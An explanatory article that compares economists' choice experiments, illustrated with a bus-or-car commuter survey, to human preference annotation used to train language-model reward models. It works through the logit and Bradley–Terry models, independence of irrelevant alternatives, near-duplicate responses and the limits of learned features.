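# How designed choice experiments differ from preference annotation of language-model outputs

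## Choice experiments and preference annotation: how each works

A choice experiment is a survey in which people choose between options that a researcher has built from a few stated properties, such as the price and length of a journey. Economists use the answers to estimate how much people value each property and to predict what they would choose if prices or services changed. In preference annotation, people judge which of two or more responses from a language model is better. Developers use those judgments to train the model to give the kind of response people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

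Choice experiments and preference annotation use nearly the same equation to turn choices into numbers, though the terms differ. *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo's slides for a Stanford course, equates "utility" in choice models with "reward" in reinforcement learning. Economists have had decades to learn when the equation gives misleading results, for instance when people differ in their tastes or answer carelessly. Whether a given lesson also applies to preference annotation depends on how each kind of data is produced.

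### A commuter chooses between bus and car

Suppose a city wants to know what its commuters would pay for a faster trip to work. A researcher describes two options, bus and car, by their travel time in minutes and their fare, which for the car means fuel and parking. Time and fare are attributes, which are properties of an option that the researcher names and sets. The simplest experiments on the value of travel time also vary only time and cost, according to *Understanding valuation of travel time changes* (Ojeda-Cabral, Hess and Batley, 2016).

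Each attribute gets a few levels. The bus takes 30, 40 or 50 minutes and costs €1, €2 or €3. The car takes 20, 30 or 40 minutes and costs €4, €6 or €8. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible pairs of a bus trip and a car trip. In 27 of them the car costs more and is no faster, so most people would take the bus and the researcher would learn little. From the other 54 the researcher picks ten, taking care that time and fare do not always move together, and puts them to each commuter one at a time. The options that a person chooses between in one task are the choice set. Five of the ten tasks might look like this, with the answers of one imaginary commuter:

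| Task | Bus | Car | Extra fare per minute saved | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 min, €2 | 20 min, €6 | €0.20 | car |
| 2 | 50 min, €2 | 20 min, €6 | €0.13 | car |
| 3 | 30 min, €1 | 20 min, €8 | €0.70 | bus |
| 4 | 50 min, €3 | 30 min, €4 | €0.05 | car |
| 5 | 40 min, €1 | 30 min, €6 | €0.50 | bus |

This commuter will pay 20 cents to save a minute but not 50, so they seem to value a minute at somewhere between the two. The commuter sees only the travel times and fares for bus and car, from which the researcher calculates the column of prices per minute.

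Economists call such answers stated preferences, as opposed to revealed preferences, which they infer from real purchases and trips. The drawback of stated preferences is that respondents don't take the trips they choose. The advantage is that a researcher can build a trade-off into every task, while real trips often involve none (the quickest road may also be the cheapest).

Real experiments are larger but have the same parts. *The Mixed Logit Model* (Hensher and Greene, 2002) describes a survey of 274 long-distance car drivers in New Zealand. Interviewers with laptops met the drivers face to face, and each driver completed 16 tasks, giving 4,384 cases. Each task compared the road the driver currently used with three hypothetical ones: a two-lane road, a four-lane road and a four-lane road with a wide grass median. The hypothetical roads were described by six attributes with four levels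 each, including time in free-flowing traffic, time in slow traffic, curviness and toll. The designers created 32 tasks, split them into two versions of 16, limited the number with an obvious best option, and shuffled the order within each version.

### From utility to the probability of a choice

A commuter who pays 20 cents a minute on Monday's form may refuse on Tuesday's. To allow for that, economists use a random utility model. Train (2012), in *Logit*, a chapter of a standard textbook, splits the utility that person $n$ gets from option $j$ into two parts:

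$$U_{nj} = V_{nj} + \varepsilon_{nj}.$$

The researcher knows the form of $V_{nj}$, up to some coefficients that the data must supply. For the commuter it could be

$$V = -0.1 \times \text{minutes} - 0.5 \times \text{fare}.$$

Everything else that affects the choice, such as rain, a heavy bag or a lapse of attention, goes into $\varepsilon_{nj}$, which the researcher treats as random. (A real study would normally add a constant for the car to capture whatever people like or dislike about driving apart from its time and cost.) The person picks the option with the higher total utility. Since the researcher sees only $V$, they can at best predict the probability that the person picks each option.

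To get the probability one has to assume a distribution for $\varepsilon$. The usual choice is the type I extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve under which the chance that $\varepsilon$ falls below a value $c$ is $\exp(-e^{-c})$. The draws for different options are independent. Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides, works through the derivation, which is short in the case of two options. Write $\Delta = V_1 - V_2$. The person chooses option 1 when $\varepsilon_2 < \varepsilon_1 + \Delta$. For a fixed value of $\varepsilon_1$ the chance of this is $\exp(-e^{-(\varepsilon_1+\Delta)})$. Averaging over all values of $\varepsilon_1$, whose density is $e^{-\varepsilon_1}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon_1})$, gives

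$$P(1) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon_1}\exp\!\left[-e^{-\varepsilon_1}\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right)\right]d\varepsilon_1 .$$

With the substitution $t = e^{-\varepsilon_1}$ the integral becomes $\int_0^\infty e^{-t(1+e^{-\Delta})}\,dt$, and so

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_1-V_2)}} = \frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}} .$$

This is the logit formula. In task 1 the two trips have the same $V$ (−5 each), so the probability of choosing the car is one half. In task 2 the bus is ten minutes slower, so the car's $V$ is higher by 1 and its probability rises to 73%. In task 3 the car's probability is 8%. To estimate the coefficients, the researcher searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable (maximum likelihood). With coefficients of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per euro, a minute is worth 0.1/0.5 = €0.20, or €12 an hour.

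The formula extends to more options, because the largest of several extreme-value utilities again follows an extreme value distribution. The denominator simply becomes a sum over the whole choice set:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}} .$$

In the longer formula, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on those two options, whatever else is on offer. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is a well-known defect. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that differs only in color. The formula then predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, so a third of drivers would switch to a bus even though only the color is new. This problem cannot arise with only two options.

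According to Train, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from that property in 1959, before anyone had linked the formula to extreme-value errors. Anthony Marley then showed that such errors lead to the formula, and the economist Daniel McFadden proved in 1974 that the formula requires them. McFadden also used choice models to predict demand for the San Francisco area's rapid transit system before it existed.

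### An annotator compares two answers about a medicine

A language model is a neural network that writes text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so asking it the same question twice usually produces two different responses.

Suppose a user writes: "I take tablets for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" The developer's software samples two responses. Response A is one line: yes, a normal dose now and then is fine. Response B is a paragraph warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, taken with some blood-pressure drugs, can harm the kidneys. It ends by suggesting that the user take paracetamol instead and ask a pharmacist. An annotator, who is not a pharmacist, reads both and clicks on B.

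The annotator gives no judgment beyond that click. The developer has the question, the two texts and the choice of B, but not the reason for it, which could have been the warning, the tone or just the length.

The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contains a similar real case from a dataset called PRISM. The question was whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL's response was "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's response, which was preferred, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and are worth checking. It was more up to date, but it was also longer and more careful in tone, and a single comparison cannot show which of these differences led to the preference.

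### From the click to a trained model

One click says little about the next question, so the developer collects many thousands and fits a reward model to them, a network that gives each response a score. Liu and colleagues describe the usual construction. The developer takes an existing language model, removes its final layer, which would predict the next word, and puts in a layer that outputs one number. Below that layer the network has already condensed the question $x$ and the response $y$ into a long list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. These are learned features: numerical properties of a text that a neural network extracts and no researcher has set. There are 768 of them in the small version of GPT-2, an early language model, and 12,288 in GPT-3. In the simplest version the score is a weighted sum of the features,

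$$r(x,y) = \eta^{\top}\phi(x,y),$$

and the probability that the annotator prefers B to A is

$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,B)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,B)-r(x,A))}} .$$

Machine-learning researchers call this the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published it in 1952 for scoring paired comparisons. It is the two-option logit with $r$ written for $V$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explicitly describes the reward model as a binary logit estimated by maximum likelihood. The weights $\eta$ correspond to the commuter's −0.1 and −0.5, and the learned features to minutes and fare. The developer usually adjusts the whole network, not just the last layer, so the features also change during training.

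The training algorithm fits the reward model by making small corrections to its weights. For example, the model might initially score A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. If the annotator clicked B, the gap of 0.8 implies a 69% chance of that click. The penalty for this comparison is minus the logarithm of that probability, 0.37. If the algorithm widens the gap to 1.5, the probability rises to 82% and the penalty falls to 0.20. The algorithm adjusts the weights for all the comparisons at once, and because the comparisons share one set of weights, a click about ibuprofen also changes the scores of responses about aspirin.

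In the last step the developer trains the language model itself to write responses that score well. This model has normally been through a round of imitation first, on good responses written by people. Writing $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the same probability before this step, the aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

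The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from where it started, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Without that price the model drifts towards odd texts that happen to get high scores. The ideal solution has a simple form, which Rawat also gives:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau} .$$

If A and B were equally likely at the start, B's score is 1.5 higher than A's and $\tau$ is 1, then B ends up $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ times as likely as A. A reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation, gets the network close to this solution. Some developers leave out the separate reward model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons with direct preference optimisation, which also uses the Bradley–Terry formula.

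### Where the judgments come from in 2026

According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, professional workforces produce the preference data for most of the popular models. A developer contracts with a data company, and the two agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. A smaller contract, of around $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer a response instead of only choosing one. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, they used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, but the researchers used only which response was preferred for training.

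Users supply judgments as well. ChatGPT has shown some of its users two responses side by side and asked which is better, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. On the public website Arena, visitors compare responses from two models and may declare a tie. Arena's annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, some eight months after it began selling such tests to companies, according to Lambert in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*.

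Language models now do some of the labelling too. In one approach, a model compares responses against a short list of written principles; in another, it simply picks the better response, as an annotator would. The proportion of human to model-generated data behind the latest models is not public. The comparison with choice experiments covers only human judgments, because a model's label is not a person's choice.

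### When people differ

So far, the model has used the same pair of coefficients for every commuter. Taste heterogeneity means lasting differences between people in how much they value the same attribute. To represent these differences, the model gives each person $n$ their own coefficients $\beta_n$, so that $V_{nj} = \beta_n^{\top} x_j$, where $x_j$ lists the attributes of option $j$. For example, one commuter may value an hour at €24 and another at €6.

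People can also differ in how closely their choices follow $V$ at all. This is scale, written as a multiplier $\mu$ on utility:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\mu V_j}}{\sum_k e^{\mu V_k}} .$$

In task 2, doubling $\mu$ raises the car's probability from 73% to 88%, and halving $\mu$ lowers it to 62%. *Derivation of the logit model*, a short teaching note by Bierlaire, works out the extremes. As $\mu$ goes to zero, every option becomes equally likely, and as $\mu$ grows without limit, the person always takes the option with the highest $V$. Choices therefore look noisier when the scale is low. Researchers conventionally set $\mu$ to 1 because only the product of scale and taste enters the formula.

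A mixed logit is a choice model in which each person's tastes are a draw from a population distribution $f(\beta)$. The predicted probability is the logit formula averaged over that distribution:

$$P(j) = \int \frac{e^{\beta^{\top}x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta^{\top}x_k}}\, f(\beta)\, d\beta .$$

The integral rarely has an exact solution, so researchers draw many values of $\beta$ at random, compute the logit probability for each and take the mean. The averaged formula also avoids the blue bus problem. McFadden and Train proved in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* that, under mild conditions, it can approximate any model in which people maximise a random utility as closely as desired.

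A latent class model replaces the continuous distribution with a few unobserved types. If type $c$ makes up a share $s_c$ of the population and has tastes $\beta_c$, then

$$P(j) = \sum_c s_c\, \frac{e^{\beta_c^{\top}x_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta_c^{\top}x_k}} .$$

Suppose half of commuters are hurried and half are thrifty. Both groups weigh a euro at −0.5, but the hurried weigh a minute at −0.2 and the thrifty at −0.05. In task 1, the hurried choose the car with probability 88% and the thrifty with probability 27%. The average is 57.5%, which isn't the probability for any individual commuter.

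Data have panel structure when they contain several choices by the same identified person. If a commuter answers ten questions and the file records a respondent number with each answer, a mixed logit can hold that person's $\beta_n$ fixed across all ten. Without those numbers, the model has to treat the answers as separate choices.

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Adding 5 to the utility of both the bus and the car changes no choice probabilities, so choices can identify only differences in utility, not its level. The same is true of reward models, separately for each question. If the score of every possible response to the ibuprofen question rises by the same amount, the model predicts the same clicks. A score of 1.2 for response B can therefore be interpreted only relative to the score of A.

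### The two procedures side by side

| | Choice experiment | Preference annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | A few, which the researcher names and sets | None set in advance; a network extracts hundreds or thousands of learned features |
| Choice sets | The researcher designs and assigns them | A user or annotator writes the prompt and a model writes the responses |
| Judgments per person | Often ten or more, with a respondent number | Anything from one click by a user to weeks of work by an annotator |
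| People | Respondents from a population of interest, such as New Zealand drivers | Hired annotators, or users who happen to vote |
| Verifiability | The form states minutes and fare | The annotator may be unable to check whether the advice is true |
| Use of the result | To value attributes and predict demand | To train a language model towards higher scores |

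## The case for carrying the lessons over

The shared formula suggests a short argument for treating preference annotation as one more kind of choice data:

1. Fitting a reward model is maximum-likelihood estimation of a logit.
2. Econometric results about the logit hold for any data of that form.
3. So the lessons of choice experiments apply to preference annotation.

Researchers from several fields support step 1. Rawat connects McFadden's logit to direct preference optimisation through models of people who make a series of choices over time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the objective used to train the language model as "a familiar object" for economists. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) translate the terms of fine-tuning into those of choice modelling. A prompt is the context of a choice, a response is an item, and the responses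 on offer are an assortment, like the products on a shelf. Fine-tuning then means fitting a choice model, and direct preference optimisation is the special case of a logit with two items.

Lessons from choice experiments have practical uses in preference annotation. Annotators who see several responses can pick the best or rank the top few, and Tang and Feng train models on those answers directly instead of breaking them into pairs. On two small open models, versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, their method beat the usual pairwise methods on two public benchmarks.

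Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, borrows more deeply. The logit is only one guess about how a gap in reward turns into a probability of being chosen. Kallus drops the guess and assumes only that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \Phi\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ can be any curve that rises from 0 to 1. Econometricians call this a semiparametric single-index model: the question and both responses affect the choice through a single number, and the data determine the shape of the curve. They have studied such models since the 1970s. Kallus adapts their estimators so that the unknown quantity is an entire language model rather than a handful of coefficients. So even if annotators don't follow the logit exactly, there may be econometric tools for the data they produce.

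Step 1 is therefore sound. Step 2 is true of some lessons, such as independence of irrelevant alternatives, and false of others.

### Four answers about Oppenheimer

The logit predicted wrongly in the blue bus example because two of the three options were practically the same. According to the manual for the statistics package Stata, a model has independence of irrelevant alternatives only if its errors are independent across options. A commuter who likes buses for some unrecorded reason likes both of them, so the errors for the two buses are correlated. Two paraphrases of one answer have even more in common than two buses, so their errors are likely to be correlated too.

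Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, worked out what this does to a reward model. Their question was "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tends to give a bare no, while GPT-4 adds who Oppenheimer was. Suppose 70% of annotators want the fuller answer and 30% the short one, and each annotator sees one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The short answer gets 30% of the choices. The other 70% is spread over three nearly identical responses, which get about 23.3% each. To reproduce those shares, the logit has to score the short answer higher:

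$$r_{3.5} - r_4 = \ln\frac{0.300}{0.233} \approx 0.25 .$$

This reward model predicts that a short answer beats a full one 56% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. If the annotators had seen one response of each kind, the estimate would have been $\ln(0.3/0.7) \approx -0.85$, which has the right sign.

By the same arithmetic, if $m$ interchangeable responses of the popular kind compete with one of the other kind, the popular kind gets a lower fitted reward whenever its support is below $m/(m+1)$. With three popular responses, the threshold is 75%, so a 70% majority isn't enough. A language model that already writes mostly popular responses makes this worse, because it fills the choice set with copies of them.

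Xu and colleagues also trained real reward models, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on 800 queries of each format. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. On 1,000 new pairs, the model trained on pairs predicted the choice about 70% of the time, the best possible given the disagreement. The model trained on sets of four fell below 50%. Because the experiment used simulated annotators and reported only one question, it gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice. It does show that a neural network's flexibility doesn't prevent the problem.

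Most developers collect comparisons of two responses, where this failure can't occur. But some products offer a person several draft replies and record which one they pick. Converting that choice into pairs doesn't help if the developer only pairs the winner with each loser. In the Oppenheimer example, the short answer is picked 30% of the time and wins three pairs against full answers, while a full answer is picked 70% of the time and wins one pair against the short answer. The short answer therefore averages 0.9 wins per query to the full answers' 0.7, and the fitted gap is again 0.25 in the wrong direction. A complete ranking avoids this because each annotator compares the short answer with all three full ones, and the wins are 0.9 to 2.1. Tang and Feng note that OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and split them into all possible pairs.

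Economists usually address this with a model that lets similar options share part of their error, such as the nested logit, which groups the red and blue buses together. Tang and Feng's framework allows such a model, but they tested only the ordinary logit and a model based on rankings. The ordinary logit would make the same mistake on the Oppenheimer data.

### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

Pairs remove the problem within a single task, but duplicates can still distort the reward model through the dataset as a whole. To see how, imagine giving every response to one question its own free score, with unlimited data. Let $D(z)$ be the share of comparisons in which the opponent is response $z$, and $\sigma$ the logistic curve, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show what the best fit must satisfy. Setting the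 derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

The right-hand side is the average win rate of $y$ against the responses in the data. The left-hand side is the win rate the model predicts, and it rises with $r(y)$. So the fitted reward ranks responses by average win rate, which is how the Borda count, a voting rule, ranks candidates. The average depends on $D$, that is, on which other responses the developer happened to sample.

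Suppose a model has written three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Sixty percent of annotators rank them romance, art, food; 30% rank them art, food, romance; and 10% rank them food, romance, art. Annotators compare every pair equally often and follow their rankings without error. Then the model writes a second description about food, which annotators find neither better nor worse than the first.

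| Description | Average win rate with three descriptions | After adding a second one about food |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 65% | 63% |
| Art | 60% | 70% |
| Food | 25% | 33% |

Art beats food nine times out of ten, so each additional food description gives art more wins. Art therefore overtakes romance, although no annotator has changed their mind and 60% still like romance best.

Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that under the standard method of fitting rewards, adding a clone can noticeably change the scores of the other responses. They also ran a case study on the prompt "Describe Paris", in which GPT-4o mini both wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator. Descriptions about romance got the highest average reward from the original data, but descriptions about art came first after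 the researchers added clones.

The problem arises from fitting one reward to people who disagree. If a single logit generated all the judgments, extra copies of an option would add data without changing the reward that the fit converges to. The researcher in a choice experiment chooses the options and has no reason to offer four buses that differ only in color, whereas in preference annotation the number of copies depends on how often the language model produces near-identical responses.

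Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Two clones then roughly split the weight that one would have alone. With these weights the scores are provably stable, and in the Paris study they barely moved. However, as Halpern and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen measure of distance between texts. The Paris study also does not show how common the problem is. Procaccia and colleagues say that ordinary answers to the prompt might not divide so sharply by topic.

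Public leaderboards that rank models by visitors' votes between pairs of responses provide some evidence. In simulations, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) found that a developer could raise a model's rank on some of these leaderboards by entering a clone of it. The gains were largest where many models had similar scores. They were much smaller on the text leaderboard, and mostly disappeared for the very best and very worst models.

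For Luce, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" means that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when a third joins the choice set, whereas in voting theory it means that a group's ranking of two options doesn't depend on a third. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF gave nearly all probability to the majority's favourite of two responses, then switched to the other when a third entered the data. Pairwise comparisons rule out a failure in Luce's sense, but they don't prevent this failure in the voting-theory sense.

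### Lessons from the formula and lessons from the design

The results on similar options hold whether the options are buses or texts, whoever answers, and even if each person answers only once. Such lessons are formula-based, because they follow from the equation and the way researchers fit it. Other lessons are design-based, because they also depend on how researchers collected the data. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train describe the tasks in a choice experiment as hypothetical menus, in experiments "designed to mimic market experiences". People often credit the logit with results that are partly due to these menus.

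The commuter's value of time is a ratio of two coefficients, and it is a price because the researcher named the two attributes and varied them separately. Anyone can divide two weights in a reward model in the same way, but the result would have no units, because no one knows what either learned feature measures.

A simulation by Rawat shows how much a reward model's performance depends on knowing the attributes. A simulated worker compared pairs of careers in which jobs differed in pay and amenities such as flexibility and security. All the reward models used the same Bradley–Terry formula and the same comparisons. A model with the correct form of utility reached 99.9% of the best achievable result after 25 comparisons, while one that treated all jobs as equally pleasant stayed at 91% even with 5,000. A neural network that received both pay and amenities as inputs also reached 99.9%, but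 needed 5,000 comparisons. This is encouraging for reward models if the text features contain what people care about, but more comparisons won't help if those features are missing.

Applying the lessons about taste heterogeneity also requires repeated choices from each annotator. Suppose each annotator gives only one judgment, and half choose response A over response B. The annotators might all be indifferent, or form two camps with strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the preference types, under some conditions on the responses and preferences. McFadden and Train's theorem about the flexibility of the mixed logit doesn't remove this requirement, because a model that can represent a pattern of tastes still needs data to identify it.

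The best-known lessons divide as follows:

| Lesson | Kind | What it needs besides the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reveal differences in utility, not its level | Formula-based | Nothing |
| Choices reveal only the product of scale and taste | Formula-based | Nothing |
| Similar options in one choice set distort a logit | Formula-based | People who treat those options as near-substitutes |
| The fitted model reproduces average win rates | Formula-based | A free score for each option |
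| A mixed logit can approximate any random utility model | Formula-based | Mild mathematical conditions |
| The ratio of two coefficients is a price | Design-based | Named attributes, one of them money, that vary separately |
| A coefficient gives the effect of changing one attribute | Design-based | Choice sets that the researcher assigns |
| The estimated spread of tastes reflects lasting differences between people | Design-based | Usually, several choices by each identified person |
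| Predicted shares apply to a city or country | Design-based | Respondents who represent its population |

Annotation also has a design, which can support results that a choice experiment can't. Kallus notes that econometricians need stringent conditions to identify the coefficients of a single-index model, and avoids most of them by seeking only a language model that gets a high reward, whether or not anyone can interpret the reward. The guarantee still requires that the compared pairs cover whatever the starting model might write, which a developer can ensure by drawing both responses from that model.

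Other conditions are harder to meet. One is that the curve $\Phi$ must be the same for every question and every pair of responses. If annotators mostly agree about arithmetic but divide into opposing groups over politics, the same gap in average reward can produce different shares of clicks, and no single curve fits both subjects.

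## Attributes set by a researcher and features learned from text

In a choice experiment, the researcher names each attribute, sets its values and varies it independently of the others. The respondent reads the same number on the form that the researcher later enters in the equation. The fare coefficient of −0.5 measures the effect of a higher fare on the commuter's choice only because the fares met these conditions. A learned feature in a reward model normally meets none of them.

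Even fares only partly meet the last condition. A commuter may assume that a €1 bus is crowded, so the researcher knows the stated fare but not everything the commuter infers from it.

### How a design separates time from fare

Suppose the researcher had carelessly chosen tasks in which every minute saved costs 10 cents: ten minutes for €1, twenty for €2, thirty for €3. Write $\beta_t$ and $\beta_f$ for the coefficients on minutes and fare. If the car saves $s$ minutes, then

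$$V_{\text{car}} - V_{\text{bus}} = -\beta_t s + \beta_f (0.1 s) = (0.1\beta_f - \beta_t)\,s .$$

The choices depend only on the bracket, which is 0.05 for the commuter's coefficients of −0.1 and −0.5. It is also 0.05 for coefficients of −0.05 and 0, which describe someone who doesn't care about money. These tasks can't distinguish the two sets of coefficients, however many people answer.

An orthogonal design prevents this because each level of an attribute occurs equally often with each level of every other attribute. A cheap bus is then no more likely than an expensive one to be slow. The full set of 81 pairs is orthogonal. Dropping the 27 pairs with an obvious answer leaves time and fare uncorrelated but introduces a correlation of 0.5 between the bus's time and the car's.

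Orthogonality ignores how much each answer reveals. In a two-option logit, a task adds

$$p(1-p)\,x x^{\top}$$

to what statisticians call the information matrix, where $x$ lists the differences in attributes between the options and $p$ is the probability of choosing the car. The factor $p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.25 when the choice is a toss-up, as in task 1. In task 3, where the car costs €7 more and saves only ten minutes, the factor is 0.07, because nearly everyone with these tastes takes the bus.

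An efficient design picks the tasks that should give the most precise estimates, often by maximising the determinant of the summed matrix. This requires a rough guess at the coefficients, which the researcher typically gets from a pilot survey. Tasks where either choice is equally likely aren't always enough to estimate both coefficients. For the commuter, twenty minutes for €4 and thirty for €6 are both such tasks, but both cost 20 cents a minute, so the determinant is zero and the two coefficients can't be estimated separately. A good design therefore includes prices per minute above and below what the researcher expects a minute to be worth to the commuter.

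Researchers who use whole texts often lose this separation. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles, from two political science journals, in which people responded to texts. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, some other property of the text might have changed along with the one under study. None of the five conjoint experiments, which vary several stated attributes much as choice experiments do, had that problem. Five is a small number, but this is what one would expect from the design.

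### Which feature do people disagree about?

Now replace minutes and fare with learned features $\phi$, and let person $n$ weigh them by $\beta_n$. Take any rotation matrix $R$, for which $R^{\top}R = I$. Replace the features with $R\phi$ and the tastes with $R\beta_n$, so that the second change undoes the first:

$$(R\beta_n)^{\top}(R\phi) = \beta_n^{\top}R^{\top}R\,\phi = \beta_n^{\top}\phi .$$

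If one multiplies the features by any invertible matrix $M$ and the tastes by $(M^{-1})^{\top}$, every person's utility from every response stays the same. So does every choice probability, including the population average in a mixed logit.

As an illustration, suppose responses differ in caution and length, and annotators fall into two groups. One can describe their tastes with those two features, or with the sum and the difference of the two:

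| Feature | Weight in group 1 | Weight in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **First description** | | |
| Caution | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 1 | −1 |
| **Second description** | | |
| Caution plus length | 1 | 0 |
| Caution minus length | 0 | 1 |

A response with caution 2 and length 1 is worth 3 to group 1 and 1 to group 2 under both descriptions. But in the first description, people agree about caution and disagree about length, while in the second they disagree about both features. No number of clicks can show which description is right. A developer who wants to give users a setting for what they disagree about would build different settings under each description.

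The same algebra applies to the commuter's minutes and fare, but it causes no problem there. A city sets timetables and fares and has no use for "minutes plus euros", so the researcher can choose the axes by their names. Neither set of axes inside a reward model has a name, so the researcher can't choose between them this way.

The data can still show how much people disagree about particular responses. If tastes have covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and two responses differ by $d$ in their features, the variance across people of the utility gap between them is $d^{\top}\Sigma d$, which rotation does not change. With suitable repeated judgments, a developer could learn that people disagree about responses A and B without learning that they disagree about length. Christensen and Compiani (2026) make the same distinction for products in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*. In their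 models, learned attributes and tastes affect choices only in combination. They exclude questions about how tastes for such an attribute differ between people, which they say "have little meaning" when the attribute has no natural scale or interpretation.

The developer can select the axes by assuming that tastes for different features are uncorrelated. The first description satisfies this assumption but the second doesn't, because in the second a weight of 1 on one feature always goes with a weight of 0 on the other. But the clicks fit both descriptions equally well, so the assumption needs other evidence. It may be wrong, since people who like warnings may well also like detail.

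Efficient design does not require named features. Mixing the features multiplies the determinant of the information matrix by the same constant for every design, so the same design remains best by this measure. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends optimal design to choosing which lists of answers people should judge. This can help a reward model learn more from each judgment, but it does not show what the features mean.

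### Truthfulness and instruction-following

Rotation doesn't change predictions, but missing combinations of features can make them inaccurate. Overlap means that the data include every relevant combination of features, and of features with kinds of people. The tasks at 10 cents a minute lacked overlap because they never offered a large time saving for a small fare, or a small time saving for a large fare.

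For text, overlap has to apply to features, because the same prompt and pair of responses rarely appear twice. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) add a condition they call latent sufficiency, which requires the features to capture everything in the text that affects the reward. If both conditions hold, and the people who judge different kinds of text don't differ systematically, earlier comparisons with the same features predict the judgment on a new pair. The assumption about the people can fail when users write their own prompts. Overlap is also often limited. For example, complete answers are seldom succinct, and work-related questions tend to get formal replies.

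To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which each response has scores from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They simulated the judgments with the reward

$$r = \tfrac14(\text{truthfulness}) + \tfrac34(\text{instruction-following}),$$

so that the response with the higher $r$ always won and ties went either way at random. They then built four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. Between the sets they varied how strongly a lead in truthfulness went with a lead in instruction-following. The reward models saw the texts, in the form of numerical summaries from the language model Llama 3, and the simulated choices, but not the two scores.

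The researchers tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training data, and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The second column below gives the share of such conflicting pairs, calculated with their formula $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which assumes that the score differences follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$.

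| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs in training (by formula) | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the row for 0.6 is close to ordinary data. Correlation accounts for only part of the 8.1-point gap in that row, because conflicting pairs are harder anyway and the gap is already 4.8 points when the correlation is zero. The last column shows the effect of correlation more clearly. As the correlation rises from zero to 0.6, accuracy on conflicting pairs falls from 64.5% to 59.7%. Accuracy on similar pairs falls by only 1.5 points, so a developer who tests a reward model on the usual held-out data would miss most of the loss.

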